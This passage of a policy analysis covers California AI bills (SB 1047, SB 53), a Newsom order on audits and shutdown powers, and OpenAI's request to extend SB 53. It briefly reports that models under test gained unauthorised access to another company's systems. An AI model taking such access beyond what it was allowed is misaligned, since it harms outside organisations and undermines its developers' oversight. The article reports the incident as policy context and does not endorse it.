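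Some of SB 1047's critics supported SB 813, so not all of them would have opposed every bill. Their support is weaker evidence that they would accept binding rules, because a developer can ignore SB 813 or use it to strengthen its defence in court, whereas SB 1047 would have required an annual audit. The letter also came from academics and researchers, so it is little evidence of what founders and investors thought.

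Opponents of SB 1047 may soon face a harder test of whether they objected only to its drafting, because they will have a chance to support a better version. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on the new audit laws and to recommend by 16 November whether California should go further. The order covers compulsory independent verification, auditors placed inside companies, shutdown powers and wider incident reporting. Several of these ideas were in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

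### OpenAI asks for a stronger SB 53

OpenAI argued in 2024 that frontier AI safety was a job for the federal government, but in August 2026 it asked California to extend SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, called OpenAI the first major AI developer to request changes to the law. The request followed an incident in July in which models that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorised access to another company's systems. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident, but the company disclosed it voluntarily.

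OpenAI wanted the law to cover models that are still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It defined serious incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development. The proposal would fill a gap in SB 53's reporting rules, but it would not bring back outside audits or set a standard that a model must meet before release.

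OpenAI had a reason to ask for this after an embarrassing incident, and a rule that also bound its competitors would put it at little disadvantage if it planned to do the monitoring anyway. Still, instead of asking only Congress, as it had in 2024, it was now asking a state to supervise frontier models before their release. The request is somewhat at odds with the politics of its president, Brockman, who gave money to Leading the Future. That group wants a national rulebook that would override laws like SB 53. But Brockman gave his own money, and a company need not share its president's politics. OpenAI may also see a stronger California law as a model for a federal one.
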